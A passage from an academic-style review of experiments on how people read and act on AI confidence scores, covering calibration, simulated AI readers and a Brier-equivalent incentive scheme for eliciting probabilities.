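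Someone can therefore be right more often and still make worse decisions. Suppose a person has a threshold of 0.8 and holds the last group's average confidence, 0.845, in every answer. She acts on all of them and loses about 0.50 per answer, because only 69.9% are right. At the group's original confidence of 0.685, she would have acted on none and lost nothing. Real participants' confidence varied from answer to answer, so this example only illustrates the risk. Sun and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a model in which people choose how much to invest based on their confidence.

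The benefit also depends on whether people and models struggle with the same questions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) in which a system's confidence scores influenced which recommendations people accepted but did not improve their decisions. People had trouble with the same cases as the system. In Sun and colleagues' data, the correlation between people's initial confidence and the models' was only 0.08, so a model could often help someone who was unsure.

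If people misread confidence in a predictable way, a writer could try to compensate. Devic and colleagues cite Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), who found that people performed better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice. Suppose a reader moves only halfway from 0.5 towards any number she sees. For a claim with a 70% chance of being true, writing "70%" leaves her at 0.6, while writing "90%" leaves her at 0.7. If we apply a proper scoring rule to her belief, "90%" scores better on average, even though "70%" would score better if we applied the rule to the printed number. But the exaggeration would mislead anyone who took it literally, and Sun and colleagues' participants already trusted the models too much.

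### How the experiments measured readers

Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, and the LACIE researchers excluded answers their workers knew. Sun and colleagues recorded people's beliefs before showing them anything, which preserves the effect of prior knowledge. In their experiment, seeing an answer and its confidence raised accuracy by 11.9 points when people's initial confidence was at or below the median, but by only about 3 points when it was higher. Readers who managed to ignore what they knew would resemble the less confident group, so telling readers to do this may overstate how much a text helps an informed audience. None of these experiments measured how well people can follow such an instruction.

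In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as simulated readers to test AI-written explanations of electricity forecasts on five tasks. The same two models had written the explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on four of the tasks. On the fifth, they reduced the rate at which the models recognised forecasts based on corrupted data from 30% to 15%. Lukassen and colleagues think the problem may be worse for people but say that human tests are still needed, so the result is evidence only about models as readers.

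A good test of a simulated reader would give it and people the same texts and compare how each responds to a change in wording. Matching people's average ratings is not enough. In the puzzle study, the two hedged versions sounded almost equally confident on average, but people accepted 36% of wrong pieces in one and 50% in the other. The difference depended on which messages were hedged, so a simulated reader has to reproduce people's reactions to right and wrong answers separately.

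What the studies measured also limits their conclusions. In the puzzle study, participants gave both a probability and an action, but the action was hypothetical and could not affect the recorded game. Villavicencio and colleagues observed real searches and clicks, but they measured confidence on a scale from 1 to 5, which is not a probability and cannot be given a Brier score. Their measure of agreement also counts people who would have given the same answer without the AI. Neither study can therefore fully separate wrong beliefs from bad choices.

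Of these three experiments, only Sun and colleagues' paid people for accurate probabilities. Suppose a participant states confidence c in an answer that has probability p of being right. A computer draws a random number X between 0 and 1. If X is below c, she wins a prize if her answer is right. Otherwise, she wins it with probability X. Her overall chance of winning is

cp + (1 − c²)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (c − p)²/2.

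Only the last term depends on c, and it is half the squared distance between c and p. The payment is therefore strictly proper and equivalent to the Brier score. But the incentive is weak, because someone who states 0.845 when the true probability is 0.7 lowers her chance of the prize by only about one percentage point.

The other two studies paid by the hour, so participants had no financial reason to form accurate beliefs. This may matter most for the results on checking, because searching took effort and earned no reward. People might check more carefully if the medical question concerned their own health.
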